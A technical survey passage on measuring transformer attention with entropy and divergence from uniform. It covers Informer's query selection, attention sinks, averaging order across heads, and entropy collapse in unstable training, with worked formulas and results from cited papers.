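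In the same notation, KL(p, uniform) is Σ pⱼsⱼ − log Σ e^sⱼ + log n. Its first term is the attention-weighted average of the scores, so a position with almost no weight has almost no influence. KL(uniform, p) counts every position equally, so lowering one score keeps raising the result even when that position's weight is already negligible. The two are easy to mix up. *Efficient Conformer with Prob-Sparse Attention Mechanism for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) labels the score as the divergence of attention from uniform but prints the formula for the reverse.

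Two made-up rows of attention weights over 1,000 positions show how much the order matters. In the "ten omitted" row, 990 positions share the weight equally and the other ten have scores 20 lower, so they get almost no weight. In the "one favoured" row, one position has 10% of the weight and the other 999 share the rest equally. The last column gives the value of the shortcut that Informer uses in practice.

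| Row | KL(p, uniform) | KL(uniform, p) | Maximum score minus mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten omitted | 0.010 | 0.190 | 0.20 |
| One favoured | 0.367 | 0.100 | 4.70 |

KL(uniform, p) puts the ten-omitted row farther from uniform than the one-favoured row, and KL(p, uniform) reverses that order. KL(p, uniform) suits Informer's purpose better. Making the ten-omitted row uniform would mean moving only 1% of its weight, compared with 9.9% for the one-favoured row, so the ten-omitted row's output is usually very close to the mean of the values.

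A low score means the row is close to uniform, whichever direction of the divergence is used. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of weight that would have to move to make the row uniform is at most the square root of half the divergence. A high KL(uniform, p), however, can be a false alarm caused by a few near-zero weights. Informer computes only a fixed number of queries exactly, so a false alarm can take the place of a query that needs exact computation.

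### The algorithm and its shortcuts

Calculating KL(uniform, p) for every query would require all n² scores, which is the cost the method is supposed to avoid. Informer therefore estimates it:

1. For each query, draw a random sample of keys and compute only their scores.
2. Rank the queries by their maximum sampled score minus their mean sampled score.
3. Compute exact attention over all keys for the queries at the top of the ranking.
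4. Give every other query the mean of the value vectors.

The numbers of sampled keys and exact queries are both proportional to log n, with a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to 5. With 720 positions and the logarithm rounded up to 7, the head samples 35 keys per query and computes 35 queries exactly. This requires 50,400 scores, about a tenth of the number in full attention, and the other 685 queries receive the mean. Each head selects queries separately, so a position that receives the mean in one head may get exact attention in another.

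The maximum minus the mean is not just a rougher version of the divergence. If p_max is the largest weight in the row, then

maximum − mean = KL(uniform, p) + log(n·p_max)

The extra term is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest weight to its uniform share. It makes the shortcut sensitive to tall peaks and puts the table's two rows in the right order for picking queries. The shortcut can exceed the divergence by anything from 0 to log n, so the two can rank queries differently. Zhou and colleagues argue that the rankings usually agree, but their argument assumes normally distributed keys and a larger variance for the query with the larger shortcut score, and even then the result holds only "with high probability". With normally distributed scores and many positions, both directions of KL also approach half the variance of the scores, so the choice between them would hardly matter. The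 scores are not normally distributed when one is far above all the others.

The sampling is probably the weaker step. If a query attends to a single key out of 720, a sample of 35 contains that key less than 5% of the time. When the sample misses it, the sampled scores can look flat, and the query gets the mean even though its attention is as concentrated as possible. This may matter less for smooth time series, because neighbouring readings tend to have similar keys and a peak is likely to cover several of them.

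In Spacetimeformer, another forecasting project, the routine that picks queries divides the sum of the sampled scores by the number of all keys instead of the number sampled. With 35 keys sampled out of 720, this shrinks the mean to about a twentieth of the correct value. A query whose scores all equal 10 attends uniformly and should get a rating of 0, but it gets 9.5. For masked attention, the same code fills in a running sum of the values, although the argument supports a running mean.

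Hugging Face's *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Informer* (2023) includes a version that draws a much larger sample for stability. When there are as many queries as keys, the sample is as large as the set of keys. The division then gives a true mean, but the scoring step again computes n² products.

### Accuracy, and whether the selection mattered

In theory, the time and memory for Informer's attention grow as n log n rather than n². Zhou and colleagues compared Informer with an otherwise identical version that used full attention. Across 50 comparisons on single-variable forecasts, Informer had the best result in 32 and the full-attention version in 12. On forecasts with several variables, Informer had the best result in 33 and the full-attention version in 14.

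Results were less favourable in a separate experiment on electrical equipment data, which used smaller models so that full attention would fit in memory for longer inputs. The figures are mean squared errors, where lower is better.

| Hours forecast | Hours of history | Informer | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 336 | 0.249 | 0.241 |
| 336 | 720 | 0.225 | 0.214 |
| 336 | 1,440 | 0.216 | out of memory |
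| 720 | 720 | 0.271 | 0.259 |
| 720 | 1,440 | 0.261 | out of memory |
| 720 | 2,880 | 0.257 | out of memory |

Full attention was slightly more accurate wherever it ran. Informer's approximation saved memory, which let it use two to four times as much history, and the longer history brought its error to about the same level.

Informer did not compare its choice of queries with a random one, so none of this shows that distance from uniform was a good way to choose them. Wang and colleagues made that comparison in speech recognition. They started from a model trained with full attention, which got 6.7% of characters wrong on a Mandarin test set, and retrained it with exact attention for only half the queries. The error was 6.5% when the queries were chosen by the score and 8.2% when they were chosen at random. This is good evidence that the score identifies queries for which attention matters.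 The experiment does not test the mean-of-values argument, however, because skipped queries kept their own value vector instead of receiving the mean.

In the same experiments, training from scratch with the selection did worse than full attention, with an error of 7.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the score needing a reasonably reliable model to begin with. Keeping fewer than 35% of the queries also did worse than full attention, whereas Informer keeps about 5% at a length of 720.

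In forecasting, the choice of queries may matter less. *Long-term series forecasting with Query Selector* (2021) reports the impression, from experiments with Informer's method, that a model can train to an optimum with many different random selections, and proposes a deterministic method instead. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that one-layer linear models beat Informer and other forecasting transformers on nine datasets. For electricity use 96 hours ahead, the linear model's error was 0.140 and Informer's was 0.274. For exchange rates 96 days ahead, repeating the last known value had an error of 0.081, compared with 0.847 for Informer. If a model without attention does this well, forecasting accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence of whether Informer computed the right attention rows.

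### Entropy as a guide to long texts

Methods for language models more often keep every query and select keys. *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which each query attends only to its k highest-scoring positions. This works well for rows where attention is concentrated. *vAttention* (2025) found that a random sample of positions does better when attention has a long tail, and it combines top-k selection with random sampling. By the mean-of-values argument, the average value in a random sample is a good estimate of the output when attention is nearly uniform, while the top k positions may not be typical of the rest.

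Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, use entropy to decide how many keys each head gets while a model reads a long prompt. They divide the prompt into segments and compute each head's entropy in each segment. "Rigid" heads have an entropy below 0.00001 in every segment, which for an ordinary attention row means that less than a millionth of the weight lies outside one position. All other heads are "dynamic". The same head can be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so the method classifies heads again for each prompt.

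Rigid heads get a fixed base budget, which is 2,048 tokens in the experiments. For dynamic heads, the budget depends on how much the entropy changes between segments. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3 nats, a relative change of 50%, the budget grows by 102 tokens. Any relative change below 40% shrinks the budget, but never below the base. A head whose attention stays widely spread from segment to segment therefore ends up with no more tokens than a rigid head.

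This is compatible with Informer, although Informer seems to do the reverse by calculating concentrated rows exactly. Rows at both extremes take little computation to approximate. The mean of the values approximates a uniform row, and a single position's value approximates a row concentrated on that position, provided the method can find it. Rows between these extremes take more computation.

The entropies in this method are also estimates, since computing full attention rows would defeat its purpose. Xu and colleagues take the largest and smallest entries of the queries in each segment and of the keys in each block of text, and compute attention between these extremes. Extreme vectors tend to produce large scores, which lower softmax entropy. The method then keeps the larger of two attention estimates at each block, so a row can sum to more than one. If one estimate puts all its attention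 on one block and the other puts all of it on a different block, the formula gives an entropy of zero even though the attention covers two blocks. Both steps can understate entropy, so some heads classed as rigid may be less rigid than they appear.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the full method averaged 48.55 on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, compared with 48.94 for full attention. On inputs beyond 100,000 tokens, it ran up to 2.39 times as fast. The speed also depends on a separate step that discards stored tokens once the model starts writing. Without that step, the method averaged 48.91 on LongBench, compared with 48.32 for CritiPrefill, an earlier method that gives all heads the same budget. Xu and colleagues did not test the rigid–dynamic split on its own. The comparison with CritiPrefill comes closest to testing the entropy rule, but it doesn't isolate the rule's effect because dynamic heads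 can receive up to three times the base budget.

### What truncation discards

Whatever rule selects the keys, the next question is how much of the attention row is lost. In Fan and Tan's comparison of full and truncated rows, the JSD depends only on α, the total weight of the discarded positions. This is because rescaling the truncated row multiplies every kept weight by the same factor, 1/(1 − α), so the individual weights drop out. The formula given earlier for a truncated uniform row therefore holds for any row, with 1 − α in place of f:

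JSD = log 2 + ((1 − α)/2) log(1 − α) − ((2 − α)/2) log(2 − α)

Discarding 20% of the attention gives a JSD of 0.075 nats, whether the kept 80% sits on one position or is spread over hundreds.

In GPT-2, with 32 of 1,024 positions kept, keeping the heaviest positions gave an average α of 0.20 and an average JSD of 0.086. A sliding window gave 0.63 and 0.345, and a random choice gave 0.97 and 0.647. The average JSD for the heaviest positions is higher than the 0.075 the formula gives at α = 0.20 because the curve bends upwards, so rows that lose more than average raise the mean by more than the others lower it.

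The JSD always rises with α, so both rank truncations of a row in the same order, and α is easier to interpret. The full output minus the truncated output equals α times the difference between the attention-weighted mean value vector of the discarded positions and that of the kept positions. Losing 20% of the attention is therefore harmless if the two means are similar but can be serious if they are far apart. Neither the JSD nor the entropy measures how far apart they are, because neither depends on the value vectors.

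## Attention heads in language and vision models: the first token and the order of averaging

Informer uses distance from uniform attention to save computation. More often, researchers use entropy to describe what the heads of a trained model do. In an early example, *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark and colleagues found that some heads in the early layers of the language model BERT spread their attention very broadly over the text. In current language models, such measurements depend heavily on how the analyst treats the first token, because many heads give it most of their attention. An average over heads or inputs also depends on whether the analyst averages the entropies or the attention rows.

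### The first token and the grouping rule

An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a large share of attention regardless of the text's content. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measured its effect in three LLaMA models on web text. In the largest, which has eight billion parameters, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average. The average attention entropy was 1.21 nats with the first token included and 2.61 nats without it. These values correspond to effective numbers of 3.4 and 13.6 tokens, so the same heads can look sharply focused or fairly broad depending on whether the first token is included.

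The grouping rule for entropy explains the difference. Let s be the first token's share of a row, and let q be the distribution of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to one. Each of the other weights is then (1 − s)qⱼ. The logarithm of that product is a sum of two terms, which gives

H(p) = h(s) + (1 − s) H(q), with h(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

Here h(s) is the entropy of the split between the first token and everything else, and it never exceeds log 2. The entropy of the remainder, H(q), is multiplied by the remainder's total weight.

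Take a row with 0.7 on the first token and 0.03 on each of ten others.

- Split: h(0.7) = 0.611.
- Remainder: log 10 = 2.303, and 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.691.
- Total: 1.302 nats, an effective number of 3.7.

Without the first token, the entropy is 2.303 and the effective number is 10, although the head's relative weights on the ten other tokens have not changed.

A strong sink also limits how high the entropy can be. With 70% of the weight on the first of 1,000 visible positions, the entropy is at most 0.611 + 0.3 log 999 = 2.68 nats, or 0.39 after normalisation, so a head gets a low score even if it spreads the rest of its attention evenly.

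Dropping the first token raises the entropy only if H(q) is greater than h(s)/s. For s = 0.7, this threshold is 0.873 nats, the entropy of about 2.4 equally weighted tokens. For the row (0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005), used earlier to compare measures, H(q) is far below the threshold of 1.386 nats, so removing the first token makes the row more concentrated.

The rule holds for each row but not for averages over rows. Putting the average share of 0.708 and the average remainder entropy of 2.61 into it gives 1.37 nats instead of the reported 1.21. This gap can arise without any error because h(s) is concave (it curves downwards). For example, two rows with shares of 0.5 and 0.9 have an average split entropy of 0.509, while a single row with their average share, 0.7, has 0.611. Any correlation between s and H(q) also raises or lowers the average.

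A head's output divides in a similar way. The sink's value vector is usually short. If it were exactly zero, the output would be the q-weighted average of the other value vectors, multiplied by 1 − s. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore treats 1 − s as an implicit gate that sets how strongly the head contributes, while q determines which tokens it draws on. The entropy of the full row depends on both s and q. Reporting s and H(q) separately would be more informative than reporting either of the entropies 1.21 and 2.61 alone.

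A plain average of H(q) over heads can also mislead. If a head puts 99.9% of its attention on the first token, its H(q) describes only the remaining 0.1%, but the average counts it as much as any other head's. Weighting each head by 1 − s would fix this. Cunningham and Muça Cirone name Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B as models with more than one sink. Dropping only the first token from these models' attention rows would leave the other sinks in place.

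### Attention weight as a measure of influence

Entropy computed from attention weights treats a token with twice the weight as twice as important. A token's effect on the output also depends on the length and direction of its value vector. To include both, Cunningham and Muça Cirone define a token's contribution as

αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(vⱼ, o)

where αⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ the value vector after the head's final projection, and o the output of the attention layer. The cosine is positive if the value vector points the same way as the output and negative if it opposes it. Contributions over all heads and tokens sum to one, but some can be negative, so the entropy calculation takes their absolute values and rescales them. A simpler alternative, value-weighted attention, multiplies the attention weight by the length of the value vector and ignores direction.

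For the eight-billion-parameter model, the averages were as follows.

| Measure | First token's share | Entropy, all tokens (nats) | Entropy without first token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.708 | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.159 | 2.30 | 2.58 |
| Contribution | 0.142 | 1.79 | 2.27 |

Attention is the most concentrated of the three measures when the first token is included and the least concentrated when it is excluded. Among the remaining tokens, the effective number falls from 13.6 for attention to 9.7 for contributions. Almost all of that drop comes from direction, since the lengths of the value vectors alone lower it only to 13.2.

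The paper prints the same three shares for the three-billion-parameter model as those in the table, to three decimals, so one set may be a copying error. The contribution share is an average of positive and negative numbers, which partly cancel. In the smallest model it was 0.243, higher than the value-weighted share of 0.147, so including direction does not always reduce the first token's share.

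Attention weight predicted contribution poorly. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it explained 45% of the variance in contribution for tokens after the first and 8% for the first token. Multiplying attention by the cosine raised the figure for later tokens to 83%. For the first token, length and cosine together explained 73% without using attention.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested each measure by ranking tokens with it, setting the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recording how much worse the model predicted text. Across four models solving maths problems, contributions were best at identifying both the tokens that mattered and the ones that did not. This is good evidence that contributions track influence better than attention weights do, at least among tokens other than sinks, which the main test did not remove.

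When sinks could be removed in the test, ranking tokens by attention eliminated them early, and the models' predictions collapsed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone see this as evidence against attention weights, which they think overrate sinks. But in their test, a measure is good if removing the tokens it ranks highest does the most damage, and by that standard the collapse is evidence for attention weights.

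In another of their experiments, shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 made predictions steadily worse. This supports the view that sinks matter, even when the first token contributes little. Its value vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens (an average cosine of about −0.2), while the other tokens' vectors tend to point slightly towards one another (about 0.2). The sink therefore seems to cancel part of the combined contribution of many small attention weights. As a result, a head's output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all the attention, so describing 1 − s as a gate is only approximate.

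### Why softmax attention becomes concentrated

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, show that training can produce low attention entropy even when broad attention would do equally well. Low entropy therefore doesn't by itself show that a task requires a few specific tokens. They study a simplified head whose output is an average of trainable value vectors, with softmax weights that are also trainable. Uniform weights could produce any desired output if the value vectors averaged to it.

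Training nevertheless favours one position, through a feedback loop. The score of position i changes at a rate proportional to

sᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

where sᵢ is its attention weight, uᵢ measures how far its value vector points in the useful direction, and ū is the attention-weighted average of these values. Positions with above-average value vectors gain attention. At the same time, each value vector improves at a rate proportional to the attention it receives, so an early advantage keeps growing.

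For the logistic loss, a standard objective for classification, Varre and colleagues prove that attention starting out uniform ends up entirely on the position whose value vector was the most useful at the start. They guarantee only slow convergence, because their bound on the other weights, relative to the largest, shrinks with the logarithm of training time. For regression, attention becomes more concentrated, but the error falls so quickly that this process stops before attention reaches a single position. Their simplified model treats the attention scores as free parameters rather than products of queries and keys, and the proofs assume continuous training with no randomness.

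They also trained two-layer transformers to complete a repeated pair of tokens at the end of a random sequence. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token over 90% of its attention at positions where the model could not make an informed prediction. Softmax attention formed sinks. In their main example, sigmoid attention did not, and neither did linear attention. Sigmoid attention gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to one, and linear attention uses the raw scores.

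Sigmoid attention and other positive variants formed more sinks once their weights had to sum to one, so the exponential function in softmax does not fully explain sinks. The training objective also mattered. When only the final prediction counted, and the model had no incentive to predict sensibly at the random tokens, almost no sinks formed with any type of attention.

The difference also appeared in two seven-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, whose training was otherwise matched. On 1,000 text samples, the softmax heads put a clearly larger share of their attention on the position that received the most. This comparison used full-size models, but it measured the largest share rather than entropy.

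*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) places more emphasis on what a head has to compute. It proves that a single softmax layer must form a sink at every non-trigger position to solve a task that depends on a trigger token. A version with ReLU in place of softmax can solve the same task without any sink. The paper concludes that the fundamental cause is the requirement that weights sum to one, not training dynamics. The two results are compatible because this one concerns a task with no sink-free solution under softmax, while the other shows how training can lead to a concentrated solution when broader ones exist.

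If heads use sinks because they have no other way to contribute little, giving them another way should shrink the sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues added a small gate to each head's output, which can scale it down depending on the input. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate shared by all heads left it at 30.1%, so the control apparently has to be specific to each head. The gated model still used softmax, so weights summing to one do not by themselves force a large sink. Attention may not have become more even, though, because heads could have concentrated on other tokens instead.

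These findings make uniform attention a questionable reference for an inactive head. A head with uniform attention still passes on the average of all the value vectors, as in Informer. A softmax head can contribute little by attending almost entirely to the sink, which makes its attention row about as far from uniform as possible. A high KL divergence from uniform could therefore mean either that the head is attending to the one relevant token or that it is contributing very little.

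### Averaging before or after computing entropy

Entropy is a concave function of the attention weights, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average row is at least as high as the average of the rows' entropies. Suppose a head processes four inputs, each with four positions, and attends to a single, different position in each. Every row has an entropy of zero, but the average of the four rows is uniform and has the highest possible entropy. Averaging the rows before computing entropy would make the head look completely unselective.

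Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, avoided this problem in a study of TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They calculated the entropy of each attention row in each sample, then averaged the results. They describe the opposite order as incorrect, which is true for measuring how selective a head is on a given input. The entropy of the average row instead measures how widely the head's attention is spread over the whole dataset.

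Normalised entropy was also necessary in this study. TabPFN groups a table's columns into feature blocks, and the heads studied attend across these blocks. The task with three input features had 4 blocks, and the task with fifty had 35. Their maximum entropies are 1.386 and 3.555 nats, so raw entropies would not be comparable. At layer 6, the head labelled Head 2 had a normalised entropy of 0.21 on both tasks, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.3 blocks out of 4 on the first and 2.1 out of 35 on the second.

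Gupta and colleagues then disabled individual heads to see which ones the predictions depended on. In layer 0, Heads 0 and 2 were about equally concentrated, with normalised entropies of 0.22 to 0.24. On the smaller task, disabling Head 2 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect in the experiment. Disabling Head 0 had almost no effect, so concentrated attention was not enough to make a head important.

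Their results do not support their further claim that a head must attend selectively to matter. Head 1 had a normalised entropy of at least 0.61 at every layer they measured, yet disabling it in layer 17 still had an effect of 0.035 standard deviations on the larger task, nearly half of Head 2's peak effect on that task.

A study of models that take both images and text seems to suggest the opposite. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) scored heads by their total attention to image tokens and raised the score for heads with concentrated attention, measured as one minus the normalised entropy. Disabling the 20 highest-scoring heads in the early layers of one model reduced its accuracy on a set of visual questions by about 28 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 20 random early heads. The score does identify important heads, but its total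 attention component could explain this result without the entropy component.

### How much the heads differ

The order of averaging matters equally when averaging over heads. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) reports results for both orders, using DINOv2, a method for training vision transformers without labels, and a modified version that adds two objectives. Both objectives use a random box in each image. In the first, the model keeps only the heads that attend most strongly inside the box and must match a second network's output for the box alone. In the second, it keeps only the heads that attend most strongly outside the box and must match the second network's output for the image with the box masked.

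They measured normalised entropy for the 16 heads in the last layer.

| Training | Average of the heads' entropies | Entropy of the averaged row | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.8841 | 0.9265 | 0.0424 |
| DINOv2 with the added objectives | 0.7492 | 0.9166 | 0.1674 |

The averaged rows are almost equally broad in the two models, with an effective number of 126 patches out of 196 in the modified model and 133 in ordinary DINOv2. An analyst who averaged the heads first would therefore see hardly any difference. The individual heads are clearly narrower in the modified model, where their entropy of 0.7492 corresponds to an effective number of 52 patches, compared with 106 in ordinary DINOv2. They are narrow only by comparison, since 52 patches is still more than a quarter of the image.

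The gap between the two entropies is a useful measure in its own right. For K heads with rows p₁, …, p_K and average row m, it equals the average KL divergence of the heads from m:

H(m) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ) = (1/K) Σ KL(pₖ, m)

This follows from writing each KL divergence as Σ pₖᵢ log pₖᵢ − Σ pₖᵢ log mᵢ, where i runs over the positions. Averaged over the heads, the first term is minus the average entropy. The second term, with its minus sign, averages to the entropy of m, because the average of the pₖᵢ is mᵢ. The average KL divergence is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence among the heads, which for K = 2 is the ordinary JSD between two distributions. It is never negative, which also proves the inequality between the two orders of averaging. Its maximum is log K, reached when no two heads attend to the same position.

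Multiplying the gaps in the table by log 196 converts them to nats. The JSD among the heads is 0.22 in ordinary DINOv2 and roughly four times as large, 0.88, in the modified model. The maximum for 16 heads is log 16 = 2.77. The exponentials of the two JSDs are 1.25 and 2.42, so the modified model's heads are about as diverse as 2.4 equal groups of heads would be if each group attended to a separate part of the image. The exponential would be 16 if every head attended to a separate part.

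Heads can each have a high JSD from uniform and still have a low JSD among themselves. If every head attended only to the same patch, each would be as far from uniform as possible, but the JSD among them would be zero. A shared sink also lowers the JSD among heads. If all heads give the first token the same share s, then by the grouping rule the JSD among their full rows is 1 − s times the JSD among their remainders. At a share of 0.7, the score is only 30% of the JSD among the remainders. If the heads' shares differ, that difference adds its own term, so the score can be high even when the heads divide the rest of their attention in the same proportions.

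The modified model, which had lower entropy and greater diversity, was better at separating objects from background using the averaged attention map. Its overlap with the correct regions rose from 63.7% to 67.3% on one dataset and from 58.1% to 60.7% on another. Image classification accuracy, measured with a classifier trained on the model's output, fell slightly from 82.6% to 81.8%. Nozawa and colleagues report entropies for only these two models, which is not enough to establish that the diversity caused the improvement.

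Much simpler changes to training can also narrow a head's attention. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained small vision transformers with and without CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. The full training recipe that included CutMix gave lower entropy and shorter attention distances in the early layers on all three datasets. When they tested the recipe's components separately on one dataset, the most local head had an average attention distance of at most 0.024 of the image diagonal in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it. They attribute this to CutMix forcing the model to classify from parts of a picture, which favors heads that pick up local detail.

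## Entropy collapse: concentrated attention and failed training runs

Low attention entropy is common in trained models that work well. During training, however, entropy often falls sharply in failing runs, where the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) oscillates or grows without limit. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) named this pattern entropy collapse and proposed a way to prevent it. Later work found near-zero entropy in healthy runs too, and there is now fairly good evidence that the collapse is mostly a symptom of a problem in the weights.

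### Entropy in unstable runs

Zhai and colleagues averaged the entropy of attention rows over positions, heads and examples. In a well-tuned vision transformer, sharp dips in this average coincided with an oscillation in the loss early in training. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero in all layers and the run diverged. They also saw entropy collapse and divergence together in machine translation and speech recognition.

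An average that low means nearly all heads have collapsed, but a higher average doesn't rule out collapse in a single head. If one of twelve heads drops from 4 nats to 0 and the others stay at 4, the average only falls to 3.67.

### Cutting the temperature

These observations do not show whether low entropy causes instability, so Zhai and colleagues tested this by lowering the entropy directly. They divided all attention scores by a temperature, normally 1, and suddenly changed it to 0.1 partway through training, which multiplied every score by ten. A row of attention weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), for example, would become about (0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001), and its entropy would fall from 1.33 nats to 0.02.

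The outcome depended on the timing of the cut. At epoch 10 (after ten passes through the training data), the learning rate was still rising from its low starting value, a phase called warmup. A cut at that point drove entropy in the first block almost to zero and made training unstable. The same cut at epoch 50 reduced entropy less, and the model recovered, although it ended up less accurate than one trained without the cut. The model also recovered from cuts at epochs 30 and 80.

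Zhai and colleagues explain the difference by the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction. When sharpness exceeds a threshold, each training step overshoots by more than the last. For their optimiser, the threshold is about 38 divided by the learning rate. Cutting the temperature at epoch 10 pushed sharpness above this threshold, but the cut at epoch 50 did not. Sharpness also stayed below the threshold after milder cuts at epoch 10, to temperatures between 0.16 and 1. Raising the temperature to 100 increased entropy and temporarily hurt performance, but the model recovered, so an abrupt change alone was not enough to destabilise training.

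This experiment is good evidence that suddenly sharpening attention early in training can destabilise a model, but weaker evidence that low entropy causes the damage. A temperature of 0.1 also multiplies each attention row's sensitivity to its scores by ten, separately from the effect of the row's new shape. The experiment therefore changed the gradients (which determine how training adjusts the weights) as well as the entropy. It also does not show that falling entropy starts the failures that occur without intervention. Zhai and colleagues say that a causal relationship remains unclear.

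### A lower bound on entropy

Zhai and colleagues also proved how low the entropy of a row can go for a given size of the scores. Let X be the matrix of token vectors, and let W_Q and W_K be the weight matrices that turn them into queries and keys. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖, is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Define

σ = ‖W_K W_Qᵀ‖ · ‖XXᵀ‖

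This product is at least as large as the spectral norm of the whole matrix of attention scores, so no row of scores can be longer than σ. For n tokens, every attention row then satisfies

H ≥ log(1 + (n − 1)β) + σ√(n(n − 1)) β / (1 + (n − 1)β), with β = exp(−σ√(n/(n − 1)))

The proof uses the row of scores with the lowest entropy among all rows with norm at most σ. In that row, one score is high and all the others are equal. The high score exceeds the others by σ√(n/(n − 1)), and β is the weight on a low-scoring position divided by the weight on the high-scoring one.

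For 1,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is 6.91 nats, and the bound gives the following values.

| σ | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Largest weight in that row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.40 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 95.7% |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 99.9998% |

Doubling the norm from 10 to 20 lowers the minimum entropy by a factor of about 11,000, so modest growth in the weights can remove almost all of the protection against collapse.

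A small norm guarantees high entropy, but a large norm allows both high and low entropy. For example, attention is uniform whenever all scores are equal, however large they are. The bound is very loose for realistic scores. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent random scores with a variance of 1 has a spectral norm of about 63. At that norm, the lower bound on entropy is practically zero, but the matrix's rows have an entropy of about 6.4 nats. This makes the bound more useful as a reason to monitor the weights than as a way to predict entropy.

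*Learning Less Is More* (2026) gives a simpler necessary condition for a sharp row. For one of n positions to receive at least 1 − ε of the attention, the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least log((n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). With 1,000 positions, putting 99% of the attention on one of them requires a difference of at least 11.5. Entropy therefore cannot approach zero unless the range of scores grows.

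### Controlling the spectral norm

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ/‖W‖) W

where γ is a single trainable number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of Ŵ is then simply the size of γ. The norm can still grow, but only as fast as training changes that one number. In an ordinary matrix it can grow much faster. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, their analysis of an idealised step of Adam, a standard optimiser, gives an update with a spectral norm of at least 19.6 times the learning rate when signal and noise are equally strong.

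The remedy was tested on a vision transformer with two learning rates, two batch sizes, and training with or without warmup. Seven of the eight combinations diverged under the standard recipe, but all eight converged with the remedy, with an average accuracy of 81.4% on ImageNet, a large image classification dataset. Letting γ change seems essential for accuracy. In a separate comparison, a version that fixed the norm trained stably but reached only 69.8%, compared with 82.2% for the full method.

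In translation models with 50 encoder and 50 decoder layers, all three standard runs failed and all three runs with the remedy succeeded. At 100 layers each, every run with only the remedy failed. Two of three runs diverged with only DeepNorm, a method that rescales the connections around each layer, but none diverged when the two methods were combined. At 50 layers, DeepNorm alone was already stable, and adding the remedy lowered the score on the standard measure of translation quality from 29.2 to 28.3.

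These results show that controlling the weights' norms makes training more robust. They don't establish that higher entropy was the reason, because Zhai and colleagues applied the remedy to every linear layer, including those outside attention. In the vision experiment, they also removed layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, from the models that used the remedy.

### Benign and malignant collapse

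Qi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, found attention maps (the matrices formed by the attention rows of all tokens) with almost zero entropy in a run that trained normally. Each token attended almost entirely to itself, so the maps were close to the identity matrix. Qi and colleagues call this benign collapse. Attention then does little more than apply the same linear function to each token separately, which limits what the model can learn but does not crash training.

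In malignant collapse, the map is also low-rank, meaning its rows are all combinations of a few patterns. Entropy alone cannot identify this case, as three small maps show.

| Map | Rows | Entropy of each row (nats) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identity | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 0.112 | 3 |
| Shared target | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) three times | 0.112 | 1 |
| Uniform | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) three times | 1.099 | 1 |

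The first two maps have the same entropy. With the near-identity map, each token mostly keeps its own value vector, so the outputs remain different. With the shared-target map, all three tokens receive the same output. The uniform map also gives all three tokens the same output, although its entropy is as high as possible.

The gap between the two orders of averaging, introduced above for heads, can also distinguish the first two maps if we compute it over the rows of each map. The average row of the near-identity map is uniform, so its gap is 1.099 − 0.112 = 0.987 nats, while the gap for the shared-target map is zero. Anyone who already records attention entropy could record this gap with little extra work.

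However, heads that attend almost entirely to an attention sink have low-entropy, low-rank attention maps even in working language models, so such a map in a single head does not prove that training has failed.

Qi and colleagues trace malignant collapse to the matrix W_QᵀW_K (in their notation), which determines the attention scores. They measured how much of its "spectral energy", the sum of its squared singular values, came from the largest few. In a successful run, the energy was spread over many directions, while in a crashed run fewer than ten held nearly all of it. The largest singular value also jumped to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. Their theorem is that if the token vectors and this matrix are low-rank, and the matrix has a few very large singular values, the attention map will very probably be sparse and low-rank. The proof is rather informal because it assumes that softmax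 does not significantly change the rank.

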